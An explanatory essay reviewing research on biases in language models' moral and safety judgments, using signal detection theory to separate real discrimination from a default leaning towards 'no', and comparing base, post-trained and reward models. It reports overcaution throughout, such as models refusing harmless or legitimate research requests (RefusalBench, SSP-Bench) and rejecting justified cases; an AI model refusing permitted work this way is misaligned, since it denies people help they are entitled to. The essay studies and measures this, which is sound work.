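Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) looked for the origin of the biases they found in language models' moral judgments. Their PNAS paper, *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, reports four studies, which Dolan (2025) describes in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. In the first, they gave 285 people in the United States and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 Instruct) 13 moral dilemmas and 9 collective action problems, in which self-interest conflicts with the good of a group. In the dilemmas, the models endorsed doing nothing more often than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. This preference for inaction is called *omission bias*.

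The second study, with 474 new participants, used reworded versions of the dilemmas. A consistent respondent who answers "no" to "Do you leave the meeting to help?" should answer "yes" to "Do you stay in the meeting?" The models often answered "no" to both. In a third study, the researchers found the same biases with everyday conflicts adapted from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the yes–no bias on the Reddit cases was 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 in the four models. It also reports an omission bias: the models chose to help others 99.25 percent of the time on average when helping required no action, but only about half the time when it required action. People chose to help about half the time in both cases.

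The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chat version showed strong omission and yes–no biases. The pretrained version showed neither bias, and neither did Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from fine-tuning for chatbot use.

"Probably" is about the right level of confidence. Centaur is a useful control because it shows that further training does not produce the biases by itself. But it learned to imitate people, who show little yes–no bias, so its result is unsurprising. The pretrained model's result is also less informative than it looks, because a model that answered almost at random would show neither bias. The comparison covers only one model family.

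These studies show that models inherit some default rejection from the base model and acquire some in post-training. Base models already refuse many harmful requests when the prompt looks like a conversation with an assistant, and post-training raises the refusal rate. The leaning towards "no" in moral dilemmas seems to come mostly from post-training, at least in Llama 3.1.

### Why a base model's verdict is hard to measure

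A base model's answer can depend as much on the order of the options as on their content. *When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) compared *decision models*, which return probabilities for a fixed list of options instead of writing text, with the models they were built from. In one task, the models had to guess whether the writer of a child's phrase was female, male or non-binary. Changing only the order of the options changed the top answer in 22 to 63 percent of cases in the three underlying Qwen models.

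Havinga calls all three models base models, but only Qwen3.5-4B-Base has a name that marks it as a model without assistant training. Reordering changed 34 percent of its choices. It also made many plain errors, and 37 percent of its answers about control phrases describing a boy said that a girl had written them. Kev 4B, a decision model built on it, made this mistake in only 11 percent of its answers, but reordering still changed 30 percent of its choices. The training that improved the model's reading of the phrases therefore barely reduced its sensitivity to order.

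The order of the answer options can hide a base model's leaning. Suppose a model favors "acceptable" by 0.3 nats and favors whichever option comes first by 1 nat. If "acceptable" comes first, its log-odds are 1.3 and its probability is 0.79. If it comes second, its log-odds are −0.7 and its probability is 0.33. A researcher who tested only one order would find a clear verdict that the other order would reverse. Averaging the two log-odds gives 0.3, the model's actual leaning, as long as the two effects add up.

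Changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was also enough to change models' moral choices in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025). Post-training doesn't eliminate such effects. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) found at least one effect of answer format in every configuration of ten leading assistants.

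Comparing two cases in the same format is safer, because a constant preference for a position or label largely cancels out. Havinga's moral questions do this by asking how acceptable it is, from 1 to 7, to harm a man or a woman to prevent a catastrophe. When the harm was harassment and the catastrophe a nuclear apocalypse, Qwen3.5-4B-Base rated harming the man 0.46 points more acceptable than harming the woman, and Kev rated it 0.93 points more acceptable. This leaning was present before Kev's training and roughly doubled afterwards. Havinga treats such comparisons as indicative only, because the two models give their answers through different mechanisms.

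Training can also weaken a default. Some questions asked which of two people fit a description but gave no evidence to decide, such as which of two latecomers was the secretary. Qwen3.5-4B-Base picked one of the people 48 percent of the time. Kev did so 13 percent of the time and otherwise answered that there was not enough information.

### Model size

There is little good evidence that these leanings change with scale. In Havinga's data, the harassment gap grows with the size of the underlying Qwen model, from 0.46 points at 4 billion parameters to 0.64 at 9 billion and 1.38 at 27 billion. But the two larger models are not labeled as base models, and the largest belongs to a later generation and ran at lower numerical precision. And a small model that often misreads the question tends to rate both cases similarly, which shrinks the gap even if its preference is as strong as a larger model's.

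Studies of post-trained models don't support a trend either. In Braun's counts, changing a neutral question to a yes-or-no question raised rejections most in the 24-billion-parameter model, less in the 8-billion one, and least in the 70-billion one. Huang's much larger study, with 1.35 million trials, found no trend in the models' biases by scale or release date. It is better evidence than the results from three Qwen models, but it covers only 18 to 20 dilemmas and no base models. A cleaner test would use base models of several sizes trained on the same text, such as the Pythia series.

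## How a habit of rejecting can look like a distinction

A model that rejects nearly everything will reject nearly every bad proposal, even if it can't tell bad proposals from good ones. Base models already refuse many harmful requests, and many assistants lean towards "no", so a high rejection rate on bad proposals is weak evidence that post-training taught a model what makes them bad. Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure separately how well a person tells two kinds of case apart and how far they lean towards one answer.

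### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose a model judges whether it is acceptable to break a promise. Sometimes breaking it is justified, for instance to drive an injured person to hospital. Sometimes it isn't, for instance because something more fun came up. The *hit rate* H is the share of unjustified cases that the model rejects, and the *false-alarm rate* FA is the share of justified cases that it rejects. Sensitivity (d') and the criterion (c) are then

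d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [ z(H) + z(FA) ]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity (d') is zero when the model rejects unjustified and justified cases equally often. The criterion (c) is zero when the model makes errors equally often on both kinds of case, and negative when it leans towards rejecting. A model that rejects 84 percent of unjustified cases and 16 percent of justified ones has a d' of about 2 and a c of 0. A model that rejects 98 percent of unjustified cases and 50 percent of justified ones also has a d' of about 2, but its c is about −1.

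The sign of c depends on which answer the researcher counts as a detection. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* studies whether a model knows when to act and counts acting as a detection, so a positive c there means the model holds back too often. The paper also gives an example of why accuracy is not enough. On a test of when to call a software tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini separate the cases about equally well, with balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but they need opposite corrections. Gemma rarely calls the tool, even where it should, while Phi calls it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't.

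When a rate is exactly 0 or 1, z is infinite, so researchers adjust the counts. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) adds half a rejection to the number of rejections and one to the number of cases. With this correction, a model that rejects all of 20 unjustified cases and none of 20 justified ones gets a d' of about 4.0. If it does the same with 200 cases of each kind, it gets 5.6. High values of d' are therefore not comparable between tests of different sizes.

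### Three constructed examples

The numbers in this subsection are invented. They show how default rejection can pass for an ability to distinguish.

A model that rejects 90 percent of broken promises, justified or not, will score 90 percent on a test with only unjustified cases. Its d' is 0 and its c is −1.28, but a researcher can't discover this from the test, because d' requires a false-alarm rate, which has to be measured on justified cases.

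Training on only some of the justified cases creates a less obvious problem. For example, a developer might train a model to accept breaking a promise in a medical emergency, but include no cases of breaking a promise of secrecy to report a crime.

| Reason for breaking the promise | Rejected before training | Rejected after training |
|---|---|---|
| Something more fun came up (unjustified) | 85% | 85% |
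| Medical emergency (justified, in training) | 88% | 20% |
| Reporting a crime (justified, not in training) | 88% | 88% |

After training, comparing the unjustified cases with the emergencies gives a d' of 1.88, and the model seems to distinguish good reasons from bad ones. Using the crime cases instead of the emergencies gives a d' of −0.14. The model has learned one exception and otherwise kept its old default. A test set with equal numbers of emergencies and crime reports would give a false-alarm rate of 54 percent and a d' of 0.94. This would look like a moderate grasp of the principle, although the model has no grasp of it outside emergencies.

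Default rejection can also hide a factor's influence on a model's judgments because, as with models A and B, the same shift in log-odds has less effect on a probability that is already near 0 or 1. Statisticians call this *saturation*. Suppose an irrelevant detail, such as the promise-breaker's favorite color, adds 1 nat to the log-odds of rejecting. A model that started at a rejection rate of 0.50 rises to 0.73. One that started at 0.95 rises only to 0.98, so it seems to respond only to reasons. With 100 questions in each condition, the first rise is more than three standard errors, while the second is little more than one and would probably go unreported. Using z instead of the plain rate only partly corrects for saturation, because z still rises by 0.62 for the first model and only 0.43 for the second.

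### Evidence from real models

No published study appears to have documented a case in which a base model's default rejection looked like a distinction learned in post-training. The argument rests on the arithmetic above and on related measurements.

In the closest case, *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, Yin (2026) trained versions of Qwen2.5-14B to judge whether evidence supports a causal claim. One version learned from claims paired with correct answers, and a control version learned from the same data with the pairs scrambled. The control rejected 91 percent of 281 well-formed claims, compared with 9 percent for the model before training. An automatic judge nevertheless marked 56 percent of the control's responses to defective claims as correct, but raters who did not know which version wrote the responses put the figure at 5 percent.

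These raters were language models, the study covers a single model family, and the habit of rejecting came from faulty training data rather than the base model. But the study does show that a model can get substantial credit from an automatic score by rejecting nearly everything. The properly trained version did far better and rejected only 1.1 percent of the 281 well-formed claims, but 276 of those claims came from the same distribution as the training data. It accepted the other five, but five claims are too few to rule out a learned exception like the one for medical emergencies.

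Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, show how a one-sided test can fail among leading assistants. They gave 19 models 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The three requests in each set had the same task but different targets: a harmless human protein, one from a dangerous pathogen, and one from an organism or toxin under the strictest controls. They also wrote 15 separate requests that any well-behaved model should refuse.

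Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 both refused these 15 requests every time, so they look equally good on that test alone. On the matched sets, Kimi refused about 95 percent of all requests, so its refusal rates for the riskiest and the harmless targets could differ by at most about 0.16, even if it had refused every request in the two riskier groups. Grok's rates differed by 0.79, the most of any model, although it ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate.

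A large difference shows that refusals track risk, but not that they are right, because even the riskiest requests in the matched sets described legitimate research. Some refusals also don't come from the models themselves. On the 15 separate requests, every refusal recorded for Anthropic's models was returned as content filtering by the provider's infrastructure, so a researcher who uses an API may be measuring a filter instead of the model's judgment.

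Tests differ on how often good safety scores reflect general refusing. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), models with higher safety scores also tended to refuse more harmless requests (rank correlation 0.84). *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no such relationship across 72 models. The correlation between carrying out harmful instructions and refusing harmless ones was −0.10, and most models refused less than a tenth of the harmless instructions. Within the seven Claude models, however, the correlation was −0.89, so a pooled result can hide a tradeoff within one developer's models. When a model has a low rate of harmful behavior, its responses to harmless requests must also be measured to tell whether it is distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or refusing both.

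Evidence about partial training is thinner. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* tests models on whether using a tool is wise in a given situation, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room. Training four models on the correct answers raised their accuracy on new situations and tools by 17 to 24 points. On benchmarks about other decisions to act, sensitivity rose in some models and fell in others, and training on shuffled labels produced equally large changes. The improvement on new tools shows that the models learned more than an exception, but they didn't learn a general sense of when to act.

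### Moving the criterion alone

A change in instructions can make a model score as safer on a test that contains only unsafe requests without making it much better at recognizing harm. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 assistants with different *system prompts*, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's request. The prompts came from eight families, with priorities such as refusing unsafe requests, answering directly or asking for clarification. Each family had a vague version, an explicit version, and an explicit version with a rule for uncertain cases. The requests stayed the same throughout. Refusing an unsafe request counted as a hit, and refusing a safe one counted as a false alarm.

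The prompt family affected the criterion much more than it affected d'. Leaving aside variation due to the other factors, it explained 29 percent of the variation in the criterion and 8 percent of that in d'. The average criterion was 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering and 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing, and all 13 models had a lower criterion with the refusal prompts. Making the instructions more explicit lowered the criterion from 0.51 to 0.44, and adding a rule for uncertain cases lowered it to 0.36. Average d' stayed between 2.35 and 2.41, with no significant differences.

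If d' were 2.4 under both kinds of prompt, switching from "answer" prompts to "refuse" prompts would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74 to 82 percent and refusals of safe requests from 4 to 7 percent. A test with only unsafe requests would show an eight-point improvement in safety.

The study has some weaknesses. The three leading commercial models answered only 28 to 30 requests each, compared with 850 for the ten open-weight models. An 8-billion-parameter model did the first round of labeling, and in a check of 105 responses, one human rater agreed with the final labels 69 percent of the time. Two-thirds of the unsafe requests in the full set also came from a different benchmark than the safe ones, which might have made them easier to tell apart. Any such effect would change d' itself more than the comparison between prompts, so the main conclusion is fairly secure. On both measures,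 the differences between models were far larger than those between prompts.

Training can also shift only the criterion. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, researchers took four models, added a direction to each one's activations that made it answer "yes" more often, then trained the original model to imitate the altered copy. The criterion moved towards "yes" in all four, with no significant change in sensitivity. Accuracy on held-out questions rose by one to five points because all four had started out answering "no" too often.

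A rise in accuracy after training therefore doesn't show that the model has learned to tell cases apart. On other benchmarks, the same trained models gained up to six points where they had acted too rarely before training, and mostly lost accuracy or stayed level where they had acted too often. The largest loss was about ten points, for Mistral-Small-24B on a benchmark where it already called the tool in nearly every case that needed it.

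### What a "no" consists of

A model can also answer "no" for reasons unrelated to the proposal. The single token it gives in answer to a yes-or-no question selects a verdict, a word and a position in the printed list of options. Huang designed the 1.35 million trials to separate these three choices, and ran the ten assistants in 23 configurations, mostly different levels of reasoning effort.

The basic comparison uses two forms of the same moral question. "Do you approve?" requires a "yes" to endorse a course of action, and "Do you oppose?" requires a "no". Let d be the probability of endorsing the action under the "approve" form minus the probability under the "oppose" form. A consistent model has a d of zero, and a model drawn to the word "no" has a negative d. Huang measured d with "yes" printed first and again with "no" printed first, and calculated

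position effect = ½ (d with "yes" first − d with "no" first)

word effect = ½ (d with "yes" first + d with "no" first)

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest d in magnitude of any configuration, −0.91 with "yes" first. This is the sum of a word effect of −0.70 and a position effect of −0.21. The position effect reverses sign when "no" comes first, so d would then be −0.49. The model was therefore biased toward the word "no" and toward whichever option came last.

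This still leaves open whether the model favors the word "no" or favors rejecting, because "no" always rejects the proposition in the question. Huang therefore replaced the words with neutral labels such as A and B, and independently varied the question's wording, the meaning of each label and the printed order. This isolates *verdict attachment*, a preference for affirming or denying whatever the question proposes. Sonnet 4.5's verdict attachment was +0.04, indistinguishable from zero. An auditor who used only yes-or-no questions might have concluded that Sonnet 4.5 rejects too much, when it mostly preferred the word "no".

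GPT-5.6-Luna, with reasoning set to none, had the opposite problem. Its d was −0.08, small enough to pass an ordinary check with reversed questions, but its verdict attachment was +0.42, the largest in the study. With neutral labels, it tended to affirm that it approved when asked about approving and that it opposed when asked about opposing. This tendency could disappear in a yes-or-no format if the model also leaned away from the word "yes". Luna leaned towards affirming, so this isn't default rejection, but the same check could miss a leaning towards denying.

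Huang also addressed saturation. For each dilemma, the models rated the proposed course of action and its alternative on numerical scales, in 24 different forms. The difference between the average ratings gives a stance θ between −1 and 1 that doesn't depend on any yes-or-no answer. The probability of endorsing the action under the two forms of a question is then

p = σ( (θ ± m) / s )

where σ is the logistic function. The offset m measures how strongly the form of the question pushes the answer, and s measures how gradually the answer changes as the stance changes. Suppose m and s are both 0.2. On a dilemma with θ = 0, where the model is undecided, the two forms give 0.73 and 0.27. With θ = 0.8, they give 0.99 and 0.95. The push is the same size in both cases, but on the second dilemma the model looks consistent.

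The fit distinguished three kinds of result that all looked like near-zero bias. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was robust. Its offset for the answer word was −0.03, and 17 of the 18 dilemmas were close enough to undecided for a bias to show. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, and the fit found two large offsets in opposite directions, towards "no" and towards the first option. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning answered so decisively (s = 0.03) that the data were not enough to determine how susceptible it was. The precision of these estimates depends mainly on the number of dilemmas, so the large number of trials doesn't help much.

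### Tests that a default cannot pass

The simplest safeguard is to include cases that the model should accept. These should match the cases it should reject as closely as possible, so that the model can't use topic or style as a shortcut. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* builds its questions in sets of four. For example, a humidifier and an industrial dehumidifier each appear in a very dry room and in a dangerously wet one, so only the combination of tool and room predicts the answer. Weidener and colleagues also checked that request length did not differ between their three risk groups and that no technical term appeared in only one group.

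Matched pairs work best with log-odds, because written answers can make two different models look the same. A model that ignores the state of the room gives both questions about the same log-odds. A model with a strong leaning toward "no" may write "no" to both, but still give a higher log-odds of "yes" to the question whose correct answer is "yes". More training data on the distinction would be a sensible remedy for the first model, while changing the criterion might be enough for the second.

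Reversing the question separates a preference for the word "no" from a reluctance to act. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* gives each question an evidence score from −3 to 3, where anything above zero warrants acting, and finds the score at which a model switches between mostly "no" and mostly "yes". If t is the model's real threshold for acting and b is the shift caused by its preference for "no", the measured threshold is t + b in the usual wording, where "yes" means act, and t − b in a reversed wording such as "Is using the tool a mistake?" The average of the two thresholds is t, and half their difference is b.

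With the usual wording, 18 of 21 models with a well-measured threshold answered "yes" less often than the evidence warranted. The researchers also tested 16 models with reversed questions. Four of them had a preference for "no" between 3 and 4 and a real threshold within 1 of zero, so their apparent caution came almost entirely from their preference for the word "no". The other 12 were still too reluctant to act after correcting for this preference. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared yes-or-no answers with ratings on a continuous scale and likewise found a bias towards negative judgments and a separate bias towards the word "No".

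As Luna shows, reversed questions can miss a preference for one verdict. Using neutral labels or removing the answer options can expose it. Huang had models state their decisions in their own words and used other models to classify the statements. Two families of classifying models agreed on 99.3 percent of the statements, and the results correlated well with the numerical ratings (median correlation 0.87). *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (Song, Yu and Yoon, 2025) found that models tend to answer "no" when they lack the knowledge to answer, and that offering "I don't know" as an option generally reduces this tendency.

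To tell whether a model learned a principle or just an exception, a researcher needs to test it on a category of justified cases that was absent from training, like the promises broken to report a crime. Several such categories are better than one, since the model may treat any one of them as similar to its training data. The researcher also needs several kinds of unjustified cases that were absent from training, including some that share details with the justified training cases. For example, a model that learned to accept anything that mentions a hospital will also accept breaking a promise because the hospital cafeteria serves good food.

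Default rejection can't explain every failure. A uniform leaning shifts the criterion and at worst makes d' hard to measure, but it can't make a model reject justified cases reliably more often than unjustified ones. Laubrock (2026) makes this point in *Represented but misread*, which tested models on whether a person or an AI had written German texts. The models often ranked the texts in the wrong order, even though simple classifiers could recover the correct distinction from their activations. A clearly negative d' therefore points to a fault in the readout.

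### Comparing with the base model

A model can pass all these tests because its base model already drew the distinction. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested Olmo-3-7B-Base on unsafe requests and on safe ones that resemble them, using prompts that added only user and assistant labels. The model refused 56 percent of the unsafe requests and 5.5 percent of the safe ones, which gives a d' of 1.76. If an assistant built on this model had the same d', post-training would have added nothing to its sensitivity. These rates also show that a base model's default can vary between kinds of cases, so researchers have to measure it separately for each kind.

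The natural way to isolate what training added is to subtract. With L for the log-odds of rejecting,

learned distinction = [ L(unjustified) − L(justified) ] after training − [ L(unjustified) − L(justified) ] before training

Subtracting within each model removes a constant leaning towards "no", even if training changed that leaning. Subtracting the base model's result removes any distinction already present in that model. In the constructed example about promises, the learned distinction is 3.4 nats for medical emergencies and zero for reporting a crime, which makes the exception easy to see.

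This calculation depends on both models getting comparable prompts. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compares how models judge a moral violation with how readily they choose it when they have to act. With plain text prompts, the Olmo 3 base model put 0.041 more probability on the violation when acting than when judging. The difference was still 0.024 in versions of the scenarios without pressure to do wrong, so addressing the model as "you" probably accounted for much of the 0.041. The paper therefore treats the base model's figure as specific to that prompt format, not as a validated comparison with the assistant.

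A nat may also not mean the same thing in both models. When Laubrock told models what share of the texts came from an AI, the base models shifted their log-odds less than the change in the stated share warranted, and most post-trained models shifted theirs more. If training makes all of a model's responses stronger, any distinction in the base model will grow, and subtracting the base model's distinction from the post-trained model's will make that growth look like something learned.

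It is tempting to correct for this by scaling up the base model's result, but this can create an effect out of nothing. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, ran into this problem while studying whether fact-checking models doubt a claim more when the person posting it has a lower-status job. They call the difference in doubt between lower- and higher-status posters the job gap. Training had made one 7-billion-parameter model about 2.5 times better at separating true claims from false ones, so they multiplied its base gap by 2.5 before subtracting:

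rescaled change = final gap − 2.5 × base gap = (final gap − base gap) − 1.5 × base gap

The rescaled change of +0.069 looked like new suspicion of lower-status posters, but the plain change was only +0.011, and on new claims it was −0.007. These figures imply a base gap of about −0.039 and a final gap of about −0.028, so the model slightly favored lower-status posters both before and after training. Nearly all of the apparent effect came from the last term of the formula, which is positive whenever the base gap is negative. Rescaling would be right if training multiplied every response by the same factor, but there is no reason to assume this. AlDahoul and Zaki recommend reporting the plain change as the main result and the rescaled change only as a check.

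Small changes need a further comparison, because training also alters a model's reactions to details that can't matter. In the same project, training changed the response to an emoji showing the poster's favorite color by up to 0.029, as much as the effect of the poster's job. AlDahoul and Zaki measured this *drift* with four irrelevant details (favorite color, star sign, favorite season and pet) and counted a change as real only if

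change − 1.96 × √( SE² + drift² ) > 0

where SE is the standard error of the change and drift is the typical size of the changes for irrelevant details, after removing sampling noise. For instance, a change of 0.020 with a standard error of 0.005 is highly significant by the usual standard. If the drift is 0.010, the left side of the formula is −0.002, and the change doesn't count.

These comparisons mean little if a model can't do the task. AlDahoul and Zaki interpret a model's results only if the model puts at least half its probability on the permitted answers, separates true claims from false ones reasonably well, and doubts posters with a record of false posts more than it doubts other posters. Five of the 11 models tested failed at least one of these requirements. After post-training, Olmo-3.1 32B put no more than 3 percent of its probability on "true" and "false" together. The failures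 were easy to miss because each produced plausible-looking effects.

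## The same training on different base models

Researchers can test whether the starting model matters by giving several models the same training and comparing the results. The models usually still differ afterward, and some of the differences were already there in the pretrained versions. Showing that some base models resist training is harder, because the models in these comparisons often start at different levels and differ in size. Many of the experiments also start from models already trained as assistants, so a difference between two models may come from their developers' post-training instead of their pretraining.

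### "Love" and "Freedom"

A reward model, which scores answers during an assistant's reinforcement learning, starts out as a language model too. If it keeps some values from its own base, it can pass them on to assistants built on a different base.

Researchers can have a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to a question, then rank the results. An earlier study did this with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest. Another, built on Meta's Llama by the same developer with the same preference data, scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

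Christian and colleagues tested whether this difference is general. They took ten leading public reward models, six built on Llama 3 and four on Gemma 2, and gave them 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They compared how the models ranked words from a dictionary that psychologists developed to measure two themes. *Agency* covers individual goals, such as "freedom" and "success", and *communion* covers relationships, such as "love" and "family".

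On questions about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. On questions about the worst thing, both differences reversed. Without that reversal, the differences might only mean that some models give a word like "success" a high score whatever the question. In a second dictionary, which covers five moral themes, only words about care showed a clear reversal. The Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than the Gemma-based models did on both kinds of question.

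The difference in agency and communion is moderate. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, was between 0.40 and 0.43. If two normal distributions are that far apart, a random draw from the higher one exceeds one from the lower about 62 percent of the time. The Llama-based models also lean towards agency only in comparison with the Gemma-based models. Their ten highest-scoring tokens still included more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33, while the Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words.

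Public reward models differ in more than their base, though. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. The models' developers also used different data and methods.

### Training reward models on identical data

Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from two small models of similar size, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They used the same data and settings for both and minimized the usual loss for preference pairs:

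−ln σ( r(preferred answer) − r(other answer) )

Here r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function. In the main run, each model trained on about 77,000 pairs twice. The gap between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed over the next few, and stabilized about a third of the way through training. The models had moved towards each other, as the Gemma-based one came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based one came to score "families" higher and "accuracy" lower.

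In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, the gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models shrank as the number of pairs grew, while the source of the data made little difference. Christian and colleagues estimate that mitigating the gap takes about 100,000 pairs or more. But in an exploratory run, a model based on Qwen2.5-3B leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and the gap between it and the others remained at the largest amount of data. In the main run, Qwen's leaning did not shrink at all.

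The gap between Gemma and Llama also appears in two reward models that other researchers trained on more than 630,000 preference pairs. But their method deliberately preserves the starting model's ability to generate text, and it might preserve the model's leanings too, so these results are only weak evidence that a large amount of ordinary preference data would not close the gap.

The plateau in the main run doesn't prove resistance either. Preference datasets mostly compare full replies to users' requests, and few of those comparisons bear on whether freedom is greater than love. Once a model fits the comparisons, little in the training would shrink the remaining gap, much as the KL formula leaves the odds between equally rewarded answers unchanged.

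Training directly on the question can have a much larger effect. To check one of their measures, Christian and colleagues fine-tuned an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B on 360 examples that answered such questions with words like "obedience" and "hierarchy". After 50 passes through the examples, the model answered all nine held-out versions of the question with one of the ten words from its training. This was SFT of an assistant, so the number of examples isn't directly comparable with the 100,000 preference pairs. But it shows that the leaning is easy to override when the training data address it.

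### Checking the pretrained versions

All of these reward models started from instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen, so the controlled runs can't show whether the gap came from pretraining or from the post-training that Google, Meta and Alibaba had already done. The claim that it began in pretraining depends on a separate check, in which Christian and colleagues measured the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to agency and communion nouns before and after instruction tuning.

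The pretrained versions showed the same split as the reward models, including the reversal on questions about the worst thing. The F statistic for this pattern was 43.2 in the pretrained versions and 58.3 in the instruction-tuned ones, so the pattern accounts for about 17 and 22 percent of the variation, respectively, after setting aside the other factors. The split therefore existed before instruction tuning, which may have strengthened it a little.

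This is good evidence that the leaning predates instruction tuning, at least in this pair of models, but less direct evidence that the pretrained leaning caused the one in the reward models. A stronger test would be to train reward models directly from the pretrained versions, ideally from several that differ only in their pretraining text.

Size is an unlikely explanation for the split. Christian and colleagues compared seven instruction-tuned Llama 3 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, with three Gemma 2 models, from 2 to 27 billion. For each token, they calculated

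score = ½ (p + q) × ln(q / p)

where p is the probability under Gemma and q is the probability under Llama. Weighting by the average probability keeps tokens that neither model would write from dominating the ranking. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons, and the gap mostly grew with the size of either model.

The growth is harder to interpret. With Llama 3.2 3B as the fixed comparison, the score for "Freedom" was 0.50 against the smallest Gemma and 1.29 against the largest. Llama's probability was the same in both cases, so the score rose because the largest Gemma gave "Freedom" less probability than the smallest did. The largest Gemma may prefer love more strongly, or larger models may just tend to put nearly all their probability on one answer.

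The two families split text into tokens differently, so the comparison of pretrained models used only the 82 nouns that are single tokens in both. But the tokens that Llama favored over Gemma still include "Har", "Lib" and "Wis", which are probably the beginnings of "Harmony", "Liberty" and "Wisdom". A search over single tokens doesn't assign these words to a theme, even though "harmony" counts as communion. The effect is probably small, since "Har" scored only 0.06 in the comparison where "Freedom" scored 0.50.

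### Swapping the training data

Training several models on one dataset can show that the base matters, but not whether it matters more than the data. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) compared the two influences by training two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on each of two datasets: Tulu-2, which consists of conversations with an assistant, and Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. Unlike the reward models, these models started from pretrained versions.

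The researchers measured 32 cognitive biases, each as the difference between a model's answers to two versions of a question. To test anchoring, for example, they asked what share of a budget to allocate, with or without first asking whether the share should be more than 74 percent. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model showed the expected bias.

The table gives scores for three biases in the base models and in their developers' fine-tuned versions, OLMo trained on Tulu-2 and T5 trained on Flan. The certainty effect is an excessive preference for a sure outcome. Belief bias is a tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows logically.

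| Bias | OLMo, base | OLMo, fine-tuned | T5, base | T5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

In the first two rows, the fine-tuned models' scores were on opposite sides of zero. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the datasets, most of the OLMo-based models still had negative scores on these biases and most of the T5-based models still had positive ones. The base models' starting scores can't easily explain this, because on valid arguments both started close to zero and the same data moved them in opposite directions. A base model can therefore influence a fine-tuned model's judgments in ways that don't show up in its own answers.

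This also helps reconcile the result with Cheung and colleagues' finding that a pretrained Llama 3.1 lacked the moral biases of its chat version. Fine-tuning may be necessary for a bias to appear, while the base model influences its direction. But as with that Llama model, scores near zero may only reflect near-random answers, so the two base models may differ more than their scores suggest.

Across all 32 biases, the base mattered more than the dataset, but neither explained much of the difference between models. Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a point and measured the distances between points. The average distance was 1.18 between models with the same base and 1.33 between models with different bases, a difference of 12 percent. It was 1.24 between models trained on the same dataset and 1.28 between models trained on different ones, a difference of 4 percent. The silhouette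 score, which is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.104 for grouping by base and 0.028 for grouping by dataset.

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases, but their results support a narrower claim, that pretraining matters more than the choice between these two datasets. Repeating the same training also changed the results considerably. The researchers trained each combination three times with different random seeds. When they averaged the three runs that repeated a model's original training, the scores correlated with those of the original fine-tuned model at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Part of the discrepancy may arise because, to save computing power, they used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the network instead of all its weights, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000.

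OLMo and T5 also differ in size, architecture and tokenizer, so effects attributed to pretraining could come from any of these differences. A second comparison reduces this problem by using two models of similar size, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Other developers had fine-tuned each on Tulu-2 and on ShareGPT, a set of user conversations with ChatGPT. Grouping the fine-tuned models by base model again worked better than grouping them by dataset, although there were only six of them.

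### Honesty against kindness

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, also varied the training method. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each of two preference datasets, once with DPO and once with PPO (a common form of RL), for eight combinations in total. One dataset, UltraFeedback, rewards truthfulness and following instructions. The other, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, puts more emphasis on harmlessness.

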